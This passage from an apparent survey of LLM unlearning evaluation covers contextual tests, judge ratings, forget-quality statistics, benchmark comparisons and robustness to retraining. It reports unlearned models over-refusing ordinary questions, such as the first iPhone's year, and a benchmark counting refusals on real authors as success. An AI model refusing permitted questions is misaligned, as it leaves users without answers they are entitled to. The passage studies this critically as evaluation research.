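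O'Brien and colleagues also treat a model's success with the abstracts as a weakness. They reduced that success with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful text, much as RMU does. None of their models withstood the combination of further training on hazardous text and a supplied abstract. But they note that someone who can find a dangerous passage can read it without the model's help.

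An evaluator has to know why the material was deleted before interpreting the score. If the model fails to answer from a supplied page, that is a fault when the aim was to delete personal data, but it may be intended when the aim was to block help with weapons.

### The same question with and without a passage

Peng and colleagues tested Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on TOFU with 5% of the authors in the forget set. In the direct test, the model sees only the question. In the contextual test, the prompt also includes the reference answer as a passage and an instruction to answer from it, so the model only needs to copy. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, which gave 1 if the reply had the same essential facts as the reference and 0 otherwise.

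The experiment tested six methods, each run for 20 passes over the data: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, DPO, RMU and UNDIAL. On Gemma, contextual performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, and gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU left it close to zero. On Qwen, UNDIAL did little damage, while the other methods reduced contextual performance by 13.4% to 100%.

RMU's result is the most worrying because RMU had done best on the usual measures, and someone who ran only those tests would have chosen it. On Gemma, it kept a utility of 0.60 and gave no correct answers to direct questions, but it also gave none when the answer was in the prompt.

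The printed answers show several kinds of failure. In one passage, an invented writer, Hina Ameen, grew up in Karachi. The NPO version of Gemma gave Tokyo instead, and the RMU version output "sb" repeatedly. The UNDIAL version correctly gave Karachi but added details about her mother's job that weren't in the passage, and the paper marks the answer wrong.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the forget loss affects more than recall. NPO makes the correct answer less likely even when the passage contains it, and RMU distorts the model's representation of the forgotten text wherever that text appears. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it separately.

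A high contextual score can also come from memory. After unlearning with UNDIAL, Qwen scored 0.97 on contextual questions, but it still answered 38% of the direct questions correctly, more than a retain-only model would. It may have remembered some of the answers instead of reading them in the context.

### A training term that protects the use of context

The remedy adds a third term to the usual forget and retain losses:

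$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f+\lambda_r\ell_r+\lambda_c\ell_c,\qquad \ell_c=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)\right]$$

Here x is a forget-set question, c is a passage containing its answer, and λ_c sets the weight of the new term. The researchers give the original model the question and passage and record its next-word probabilities. Training then penalises the unlearned model for departing from those probabilities on the same prompt. The forget loss still applies to the question without the passage. Together, the two terms train the model to answer forget-set questions only when the prompt includes the passage.

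An ordinary KL retain term applies the same kind of penalty to retain-set prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's behavior on passages about forgotten people. The new term requires outputs from the original model, which can be calculated once and stored, but nobody has to write new answers.

The table shows scores without and with the new term.

| Model and method | Direct: judge | Direct: ROUGE-L | Contextual: judge | Contextual: ROUGE-L | Utility |
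|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.13 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.91 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.53 → 0.87 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.46 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
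| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

With the term, the judge's contextual score rose on average from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen, while the direct score changed by about two percentage points on Gemma and three on Qwen. RMU accounts for three-quarters of the contextual gain on Gemma and almost nine-tenths on Qwen. For the other two methods, the term corrects a smaller problem.

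The small change in direct scores partly reflects how Peng and colleagues chose λ_c. They tried six values and considered only those that kept the judge's direct score within 0.06 of the score without the term. NPO's score rose by exactly 0.06 on both models, or about 12 more correct answers out of 200. This is a modest drawback, but it matters if the facts are private.

ROUGE-L shows the same direction of change as the judge's scores in the contextual results, but it overstates some differences and fails to show others. With UNDIAL on Qwen, ROUGE-L rose from 0.59 to 0.68 even though the judge's score was almost perfect before and after, so most of that gain probably came from changes in wording. Qwen's repaired models also scored only 0.63 to 0.68 on ROUGE-L while getting at least 95% of the answers right.

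The gap is much larger on PISTOL, a test about contracts between invented companies. After NPO, direct answers had a ROUGE-L of 0.79 in one condition, but the judge found none of them correct. As in the marine biologist example, an answer can share wording with the reference answer and still get the fact wrong.

The new term helped less with harder passages. It raised the judge's score for RMU on Gemma from 0.01 to 0.605 when GPT-4o-mini put the fact in a longer, noisier paragraph, but from 0.005 to only 0.345 when five contradictory statements appeared beside the correct one. Peng and colleagues don't report the original model's scores on these passages, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error comes from unlearning.

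Every passage in these tests also contains the correct fact, so the results can't rule out that the model has learned to recall the fact whenever a prompt includes any passage. An evaluator could check this by changing where the passage says Lena Forsberg lived, which is Oslo in the training data.

| Passage in the prompt | Desired reply to "Where does she live?" | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | No information, or a plausible guess | "Oslo" suggests that the model remembers |
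| She lives in Oslo | Oslo | A garbled reply or refusal suggests that it can't use the passage |
| She lives in Turku | Turku | "Oslo" suggests that memory overrides the passage |
| She has a cat named Saffron | The passage doesn't say | "Oslo" suggests that any passage can bring the fact back |

Giving the model the same four prompts about someone in the retain set would show whether a failure is specific to forgotten people. The model may reasonably answer the first and last of these from memory.

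### Readable answers, and refusals only where due

The context term doesn't fix the answers a user gets without a passage. With the term, the RMU version of Gemma could name an invented author when given a sentence that identified them, but without that sentence the model repeated "Kuwait" and "author". Liu and colleagues mentioned user expectations when explaining the MLLMU-Bench results, and most users would expect a readable reply with or without a passage.

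In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the language model DeepSeek-reasoner to rate six aspects of the unlearned model's replies from 0 to 10. Three apply to questions the unlearned model should refuse and three to questions it should answer. They judge written replies partly because they found a flaw in multiple-choice tests. A model damaged by gradient difference nearly always favoured option A, so moving the correct answers from A to D raised its apparent forgetting from 76% to 100%.

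Their own method, TRU, trains the model on refusals with reasoning about whether the question falls within the forbidden topic. It combines this training with gradient difference. The table gives ratings for Zephyr-7B-beta after unlearning hazardous biology. The first three rows are for questions about hazardous biology, and the last three are for questions from MMLU.

| Aspect | What earns a high rating | Original | Gradient ascent | RMU | TRU |
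|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Little or no discussion of the forbidden topic | 0.86 | 0.00 | 2.89 | 6.72 |
| Rejection | A clear and responsible refusal | 0.04 | 0.00 | 2.89 | 6.56 |
| Helpfulness | A safe alternative to discuss | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.75 |
| Readability | Clear, fluent text | 5.53 | 0.00 | 7.15 | 7.13 |
| Specificity | A direct and thorough answer | 3.45 | 0.00 | 6.42 | 2.56 |
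| Logic | Consistent and accurate reasoning | 3.64 | 0.00 | 5.86 | 2.88 |

"Relevance" is a confusing name because a high rating means the reply *avoids* the topic. The ratings also don't follow that definition reliably. Gradient ascent produces gibberish, which discusses nothing, but it got 0.00. The first three ratings mostly reward a polite refusal, so a retain-only model that made a plausible wrong guess would probably score badly.

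Specificity is the most useful of the six ratings for finding unnecessary refusals. When Liao and colleagues used TRU to unlearn 10% of TOFU, readability on general world facts rose from 7.27 to 8.35, while specificity fell from 8.61 to 1.17. The replies read well but rarely answered the question. Averaging the three retention ratings would hide much of this loss.

Some of the printed refusals show how this happens. When the researchers widened TRU's target from author profiles to "personal information", the model declined to give the year of the first iPhone or of the Titanic's sinking. In another experiment, they removed the reasoning from the training examples, and the model refused to explain a term in Tendai Buddhism and mentioned pathogens. That version averaged higher than TRU on the three refusal ratings (8.99 compared with 7.01), because a model that refuses everything scores well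 on questions it is supposed to refuse.

Depending on the test questions, a model can also score well by over-refusing, which refusal training often causes it to do. For TOFU, Liao and colleagues calculated refusal ratings on questions about real authors, which the benchmark normally uses to check what a model has kept. They present a refusal to say which actress Arthur Miller married as a success. That makes sense if the aim is to block all author profiles, but it's a fault if the aim is to forget a few invented authors.

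### An audit without a fixed list of faults

Ratings only cover the aspects that someone thought to include. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, posted in May 2026, describes an audit that looks for differences without such a list. It has four steps:

1. Group similar prompts and collect free-form answers to each one from the models before and after the change.
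2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from a group and have it write a hypothesis about how the two models differ.
3. Give a second language model the hypothesis and a new answer without saying which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Test whether these ratings separate the two models better than chance, then summarise the hypotheses that pass.

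Testing many hypotheses creates a risk of false alarms. If none of 135 hypotheses were true and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass by luck. The audit uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The procedure accepts the hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Under its assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses at 5% or less.

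The paper audits three kinds of change, one of which is unlearning. To audit unlearning, it compares Llama2-7B with Eldan and Russinovich's model, which was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, on three sets of prompts unrelated to the books.

| Prompts | Hypotheses tested | Average number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about values and personality | 135 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA: questions about common misconceptions | 15 | 0.67 |
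| BOLD: text to continue, often about named people | 50 | 10 |

The averages come from three runs. On the BOLD prompts, the unlearned model more often left blanks or repeated the prompt, made factual mistakes, and gave vague or invented answers. Leaving blanks or repeating the prompt resembles a failure to follow instructions, and the factual mistakes could mean the model lost knowledge, so both kinds of damage may have spread beyond Harry Potter.

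The effect is small. The hypotheses that passed on BOLD had an average AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and the highest was 0.644. The smallest difference that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, so finding nothing on Persona doesn't rule out weaker effects. The paper suggests that more differences appeared on BOLD because its prompts, like the Harry Potter material, concern named people and things. This is plausible, but a direct test would compare prompts about named people with similarly worded prompts about something else.

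A hypothesis that passes the test may not be correct in every detail. For example, one hypothesis is that the unlearned model gives incomplete, generic or incorrect answers. The second language model could identify the source from any one of those features, and the test doesn't show which. The final summary of themes isn't tested statistically.

The audit costs about nine cents per hypothesis, so an evaluator could afford to repeat it with other prompts. Questions about the forget set would also be useful, preferably with a retain-only model as the comparison, because a comparison with the original model would mostly show the intended forgetting.

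### What a model judge can establish

A model judge is most reliable when it has a reference answer and a narrow question. Peng and colleagues had a person label 120 replies, and the person agreed with the judge, Claude, on 117. On the other three, Claude accepted a reply that the person rejected. This is good evidence that the judge can replace ROUGE-L for checking short factual answers on TOFU, but one annotator and 120 replies are too few to show how it handles rarer kinds of mistake.

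Like ROUGE-L, this score doesn't distinguish a wrong fact from a refusal or gibberish. It is also based only on the reply, so it doesn't show whether the fact is still stored in the model's parameters.

The six ratings from Liao and colleagues have weaker support because their judge, DeepSeek, doesn't get a reference answer and could give a fluent falsehood a high specificity rating. A second judge, Qwen3-plus, gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points lower but ranked three versions of TRU in the same order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on DeepSeek alone, though this doesn't show that users would agree with it. DeepSeek also wrote TRU's training examples, under instructions to refuse and offer an alternative. The judging prompt rewards those same features, so TRU has an advantage whichever model is the judge.

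A judge can decide whether a refusal was appropriate only if the evaluator first lists what the model should refuse. The evaluator could give the judge that list, the reference answer and any passage the model was given, and ask it to label each reply as correct, wrong, refused, off-topic or garbled. People should then check a sample of replies from every label without knowing which model wrote them.

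## Weighing the losses against the forgetting

By this stage an evaluator has scores for the forget and retain sets, labelled replies, and results for instruction-following and use of context. One model is rarely best on all of these. To choose a model, the evaluator needs a target for the forgetting and a rule for how much damage to accept to reach it.

### The target for the forget set

The forget-set score to aim for is the one a retain-only model would get, which is seldom zero because shared wording earns some ROUGE-L. With F for the forget-set score, the share of the required fall that a method achieves is

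$$\text{share} = \frac{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{unlearned}}}{F_{\text{original}} - F_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

On TOFU, Rezaei and colleagues' original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.99, the retain-only version 0.39 and the RMU version 0.19. The target was therefore a drop of 0.60. RMU's score dropped by 0.80, a share of 1.33, so it overshot the target by a third.

Overshooting can also harm privacy. Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods a forgetting score and a privacy score on TOFU. The privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which are attempts to tell whether a text was in the training data. The retain-only model scored 0.31 for forgetting and 1.00 for privacy. Gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting and 0.003 for privacy, and the researchers attribute its poor privacy to how much its behaviour differed from the retain-only model's. SimNPO came closest to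 the forgetting target, with 0.32, and scored 0.63 for privacy.

No retain-only model exists for facts learned in pretraining. As a rough substitute, an evaluator could ask the original model the same kinds of question about invented people and score its replies against invented answers. The scores would show how much ROUGE-L comes from wording alone.

### TOFU's forget quality and model utility

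TOFU's designers, Pratyush Maini and colleagues, turned the comparison with a retain-only model into a statistical test called forget quality. For each forget-set question x, they take a paraphrase ỹ of the correct answer and k similar but false answers ŷ, then calculate a truth ratio:

$$T(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_\theta(\hat y_i \mid x)^{1/|\hat y_i|}}{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)^{1/|\tilde y|}}$$

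The exponents correct for the length of each answer. The ratio is low if the model assigns the false answers a much lower probability than the true one, and near 1 if the probabilities are similar.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with the retain-only model's. If G_u(t) and G_r(t) are the shares of questions on which each model has a ratio of at most t, the test finds the largest gap between them:

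$$D = \max_t \left| G_u(t) - G_r(t) \right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of D, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. A high value is good, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. A gap of D = 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with the 40 questions of TOFU's 1% forget set, but about 0.0000002 with the 400 questions of the 10% set. Reports should therefore give D next to the p-value. The test also uses the probabilities of ready-made answers, so a model can pass it and still write unreadable replies.

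TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: probability, ROUGE-L and a truth-ratio score, each measured on retained authors, real authors and world facts. With s₁ to s₉ as these scores,

$$H = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

Suppose eight scores are 0.80 and the ninth has fallen to 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean, which is the utility, is 9/(10 + 20), or 0.30. If the ninth score were zero, the utility would also be zero.

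This sensitivity to low scores suits unlearning. After Yuan and colleagues' refusal training, for example, probabilities stayed high while ROUGE-L collapsed, and an ordinary average would hide much of that damage. But a utility of 0.30 could mean that one ability has collapsed or that all nine scores have fallen to 0.30. All nine scores are also based on factual questions, so a model can score well and still ignore a word limit.

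### Equal forgetting, unequal damage

*PPU-Bench*, which Guang and colleagues posted in May 2026, describes two methods that forget equally but do very different damage. The benchmark covers 500 real public figures from a YouGov fame ranking. Models already know about these people, so they don't need prior fine-tuning, which could harm them. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the facts from each person's Wikipedia page into basic, normal and sensitive ones, then wrote questions about them. Half of the 24,334 questions include a picture, and the rest are text only.

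Complete unlearning removes everything about 5%, 15% or 30% of the people. Selective unlearning removes only the sensitive facts about each person, so a model should forget Stephen King's 1999 road accident but remember his first novel. For personalized unlearning, Guang and colleagues ask three language models to guess which facts each person would want removed, and any fact that at least two models choose goes into the forget set. For Jimi Hendrix, the three models chose 9, 7 and 6 of 24 facts. Guang and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses can't fully replace real people's wishes.

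These results are for Qwen3-VL-8B after selective unlearning. The generation and cloze columns show ROUGE-L recall on text questions, and MMBench is the general test of image understanding.

| Method | Generation, forget | Generation, retain | Cloze, forget | Cloze, retain | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.691 | 0.780 | 0.170 | 0.352 | 90.07% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.497 | 0.591 | 0.148 | 0.273 | 89.42% |
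| Gradient difference | 0.391 | 0.789 | 0.128 | 0.365 | 84.19% |
| NPO | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.068 | 0.109 | 88.84% |
| KL minimisation | 0.643 | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.351 | 89.81% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.505 | 0.788 | 0.125 | 0.368 | 85.37% |
| MANU | 0.692 | 0.743 | 0.160 | 0.274 | 87.24% |

NPO and gradient difference lowered the forget-set generation score by similar amounts. NPO also cut the retain-set score by more than half, while gradient difference left it intact. The selective fall, which is the forget-set drop minus the retain-set drop, is 0.309 for gradient difference and −0.123 for NPO.

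MMBench ranks the two methods in the opposite order. Its questions are multiple-choice, so a model can do well without writing a full answer. NPO's multiple-choice results on the text questions suggest that this explains its high MMBench score. The NPO model still chose the right option for 55% of the sensitive facts, compared with 60% before unlearning, so it had probably kept most of these facts but lost the ability to write them out. In one printed reply, it kept restarting a sentence with "The person shown in the image".

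After gradient difference, the model chose the right option for only 31% of the sensitive facts, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the facts it should keep rose from 62% to 65%. But it lost six points on MMBench, a drop too large to dismiss as chance, and one that would matter to someone who uses the model mainly for pictures.

The comparison shows how to read the scores. It isn't a fair test of which forget loss is better in general, because NPO had no retain term here and its learning rate was ten times as high.

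Without a retain-only model for comparison, it is also unclear whether a score of 0.391 reflects the right amount of forgetting. The references are full sentences, such as "The date of birth of Stephen King is September 21, 1947", and the same sentence with the wrong month, day and year still gets a recall of 0.73. A model that had lost the facts but kept the style could therefore score well above 0.391, and some of the drop may come from refusals or changes in style.

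Guang and colleagues treat the cloze scores as auxiliary because the task is harder and more sensitive to the exact form of the answer. That is reasonable for measuring forgetting, since the original model scored only 0.170 on the forget set and its score had little room to fall. Cloze scores on the retain set are still useful for detecting damage. NPO's score fell by 69% on that task, compared with 52% on free answers, as one might expect if the model had trouble following the format.

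### Drawing a boundary within one person's facts

Using gradient difference for complete unlearning of 30% of the people lowered ROUGE-L from 0.707 to 0.149 on forget-set questions with a picture, but raised it from 0.748 to 0.760 on text questions. The model had kept the facts but lost the link between the pictures and the people. Given new photographs of the same people, it recovered some of the answers.

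In the personalized setting, gradient difference caused almost no forgetting, with the forget-set score on text questions falling from 0.688 to 0.676. The facts to forget and the facts to keep concern the same person, but the usual loss treats them as two separate sets of examples and doesn't compare them directly.

Boundary-Aware Optimization (BAO), the remedy that Guang and colleagues propose, adds such a comparison. Let ℓ be the average negative log probability per token of an answer, which is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. For each fact f to forget and each fact r to keep about the same person, the extra loss is

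$$\ell_{\text{boundary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\big(0,\; m - (\ell(f) - \ell(r))\big)\right]$$

With the margin m at 1.5, the loss reaches zero once a typical token of the retained answer is about 4.5 times as likely as a typical token of the forgotten one. If ℓ(f) is 0.5 and ℓ(r) is 0.2, the gap is 0.3 and the loss is 1.2. If ℓ(f) then rises to 1.9, the gap is 1.7 and the loss is zero. Unlike gradient ascent, this term stops affecting training once the gap reaches m, but the forget loss from gradient difference still applies and has no such limit.

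Adding BAO to gradient difference lowered the forget-set score on text questions to 0.218. The retain-set score was 0.752, compared with 0.776 before unlearning, and the MMBench score stayed at about 90%. The retain-set score fell further on Gemma3-12B, from 0.749 to 0.612.

The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are promising, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the boundary from that of stronger training. A more aggressive run of gradient difference might also have forgotten more. Comparing the two methods at the same retain-set score would test this. The printed examples don't include replies from the BAO models, so the low forget-set scores could reflect plausible wrong answers, refusals or broken text.

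### Curves, ranks and minimum scores

Each run gives one combination of forgetting and retention. Running each method at several strengths produces a trade-off curve, which shows how much retention the model loses as it forgets more. One run beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The runs that no other run beats form the Pareto frontier.

Which methods are on the frontier depends on the measures used. If lower forget-set scores are better, gradient difference beats every other method in the table above on text generation, because it has the lowest forget-set score and the highest retain-set score. With MMBench as a third measure, it beats none of them on all three, and five of the six methods are on the frontier. When two methods' curves cross, the curves also can't show which method is better, and a method with more runs has more chances to find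 a good point.

Average ranks avoid the problem of combining scores on different scales. Each method gets a rank on each measure, and the lowest average wins. On the same three measures, the averages are:

| Method | Forget rank | Retain rank | MMBench rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.67 |
| KL minimisation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
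| NPO | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3.67 |
| MMUnlearner | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.67 |
| MANU | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.67 |

Ranks don't reflect the size of each difference, so a gap of 0.001 between two methods counts as much as a gap of 0.2. KL minimisation comes second even though it barely lowered the forget-set score. NPO ties with MMUnlearner, although NPO lost half of its retain-set score and MMUnlearner lost none.

The averages also depend on which other methods are in the table. Without KL minimisation, NPO's average would be 3.00 and MMUnlearner's 3.33, so NPO would move ahead even though neither method's scores had changed.

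The evaluator can instead set a minimum utility, reject any model that falls below it, and choose the one that forgot best among the rest. This suits decisions about release, since no amount of forgetting makes a broken model useful. But it treats a model just above the minimum as equal to an undamaged one, and the choice of test can change which models pass. If models must keep 95% of their original score, NPO passes on MMBench and fails on retain-set ROUGE-L, while gradient difference does the reverse. Someone who wants a model that can still answer questions needs a minimum on both tests and another for instruction-following.

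### Comparing methods at equal retention

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, bring all methods to about the same retention before comparing their forgetting. They do this by mixing the parameters of the original model, θ₀, with those of the unlearned model, θ:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

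At α = 0 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 1 it is the unlearned one. In their tests, retention and forgetting changed fairly smoothly between these points. They use binary search to find the largest α at which the mixture keeps a chosen share of the original retain-set score, 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for the smaller Phi-1.5.

Wang and colleagues found that retuning each method does not reliably equalize retention, because the results are too sensitive to the settings. Each attempt also requires another unlearning run, whereas mixing needs no further training.

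They measure both forgetting and retention with extraction strength because ROUGE-L was unstable when they attacked the models with jailbreak prompts or retrained them. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on 5% of TOFU.

| Method | Retain, before mixing | Forget, before mixing | Retain, after mixing | Forget, after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
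| KL minimisation | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |

The original model scored 0.828 on the retain set and 0.774 on the forget set. Before mixing, gradient ascent seems to forget perfectly, but it also loses everything else. Mixing restores its retention but brings its forget-set score back up to 0.703, which undoes nearly all of the forgetting. KL minimisation and NPO still forget most of the answers after mixing.

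Neither KL minimisation nor NPO is clearly better on the scores before mixing, because one forgets more and the other retains more. At equal retention, they are nearly level. On paraphrased questions, KL minimisation does better, with a lower score of 0.152 against 0.278 for NPO.

Retention is only roughly equal across the table. Gradient ascent kept 0.778 and RMU 0.711, which slightly favours RMU when comparing how much they forgot, but this gap is far too small to explain the difference between their forget-set scores. The best method also varied with the size of the forget set. On exact questions, gradient difference was best for 1% and 10% of TOFU, and KL minimisation was best for 5%.

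Calibration hides how much damage a method does when used as published, because the calibrated score describes the mixed model and the published method produces the unmixed one. It also equalises only the chosen measure, so two mixtures that can reproduce the same number of retained answers may differ in how well they follow instructions. An evaluator concerned about instruction-following could choose α so that each mixture also keeps, for example, 95% of the original IFEval score, and then compare forget-set scores.

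### Ten methods and one combined score

Chen and colleagues, whose library also tests the metrics themselves, compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench with 10% of the people in the forget set. Their overall score is the simple average of forget quality, utility and robustness. Forget quality combines task scores, probabilities and distances from a retain-only model, whereas in TOFU it is a p-value. Utility averages scores on questions about retained people and celebrities with scores on seven general tests. Robustness measures how well the forgetting withstands attacks, including compression, retraining, jailbreak prompts and membership inference.

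| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retain-only | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| Gradient difference | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 |

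Gradient difference and MIP-Editor tie for first place, but for different reasons. Gradient difference has the best forget quality of the ten methods, but some of that apparent forgetting looks like damage to the model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to forget was 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. On questions about retained people, its accuracy fell from 37% to under 1%. A model that had only lost facts would score near chance, so this one had probably stopped giving usable option letters.

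MIP-Editor changes much less of the model. It finds the paths of neurons that contribute most to the forget-set answers, sets their activity to zero, then retrains only those neurons with a loss similar to RMU's. It preserved utility well but showed little sign of forgetting much. ROUGE-L on the forget set fell from 0.242 to 0.217, close to the retain-only model's 0.207, while cloze and multiple-choice accuracy rose slightly. In the four pairs of examples Chen and colleagues print, it kept all four retained answers and suppressed three of the four it was meant to forget.

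The overall scores are hard to interpret because failure and success score almost the same. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 0.622, and the retain-only model, which should be the target, scores 0.638. Three methods score higher than the retain-only model, while gradient ascent and SMFA score lower than the original model.

Gradient ascent has the highest robustness because an attack can't recover answers from a model that no longer answers anything. The damage from SMFA, which trains the model to refuse, is less obvious. The SMFA model could still answer many questions about retained people but scored zero on six of the seven general tests. One of those six, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains, and random guessing would get about half of them right. The model was probably failing to follow instructions, either by refusing or by answering in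 the wrong form.

Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on how they average the scores. With a harmonic mean of the same three scores, MIP-Editor would lead with 0.61, gradient difference would drop to fifth with 0.59, and gradient ascent would fall from 0.57 to 0.17. Dorna and colleagues used a harmonic mean in their TOFU comparison, where gradient difference scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.003 for privacy and 0.79 for utility. The harmonic mean of those scores is 0.009, while their ordinary average is 0.59. The privacy score almost entirely determines the harmonic mean, which would still be 0.009 with perfect utility.

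The search for good settings adds further uncertainty. Chen and colleagues tried 27 combinations of settings for MIP-Editor, nine for gradient difference and three for gradient ascent. For each method, they chose the version with the best average of forget quality and utility on the same questions used for the reported scores. They warn that this may make the scores optimistic and that small differences mean little.

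### Forgetting that comes from damage is easy to undo

So far, we have treated damage as a loss to weigh against the forgetting. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that damage is also a sign that the forgetting won't last.

They did 50 unlearning runs on hazardous knowledge, then retrained each model in the same way on different facts from the same field. For each run, they recorded the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point but not before it. For example, if accuracy was 60% at the start, 50% at the threshold and 30% at the end, retraining would bring it back to at most about 50%.

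Their explanation is that unlearning a fact mostly changes parts of the model used for many facts. To make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", training can weaken the model's representation of what a capital is, or its tendency to supply an answer after "is". They compared parameter updates and estimated that unlearning this fact affects "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Later training on other facts repairs the shared parts, which also restores the supposedly forgotten fact.

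CIR, Sondej and Yang's own method, is designed to leave the shared parts unchanged. It finds the patterns of activity and gradient that are common across many texts and removes them before calculating each update. On biological and cyber hazards in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy after retraining by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method, with a thirtieth of the disruption. When held to the 0.1% limit, the earlier methods lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so nearly all of the forgetting they usually achieve happens after they have begun to disrupt the model.

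The researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and it may differ for other models and data. They also measured loss on ordinary text, not instruction-following, and studied hazardous knowledge rather than invented people. Still, the mechanism matches other evidence. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all the forgetting from gradient ascent disappeared when they mixed some of the original parameters back in, and Xu and colleagues recovered facts from broken models by storing the parameters at lower precision.

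A 0.1% rise takes a loss from 2.000 to 2.002, a change far too small for ROUGE-L or IFEval to detect. By the time either score has clearly fallen, the model is probably well past the threshold. A large drop in utility is therefore a reason to doubt the forgetting as well, and to test whether a little training on related facts restores the forgotten knowledge.

### What to publish about an unlearned model

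A combined score is convenient for sorting a long list of runs, but a decision about one model needs the separate results. A full account would include:

- The reason for the unlearning, and what a good reply to a forget-set question looks like, whether that is a plausible guess or a refusal.
- Limits on remaining knowledge and on damage, with the date when the evaluator set them.
- Scores for the released, original and unlearned models on the same questions, and for a retain-only model or a substitute for it.
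- ROUGE-L for generation and cloze tasks on both the forget set and the retain set, with picture and text questions apart. The account should state whether the score is recall or F1, how many questions there were and how widely the scores varied.
- Counts of correct, wrong, refused, off-topic and garbled replies and of unfilled blanks, with a random sample of the replies themselves.
- IFEval results for each prompt, and results for forget-set questions with a supporting passage, an altered passage and none.
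- Every setting the researchers tried, and how they chose the final one, preferably using questions that don't appear in the results.
- A comparison with other methods at equal retention, or the whole trade-off curve.
- The change in loss on ordinary text, and the forget-set scores after compression and after brief training on related facts.
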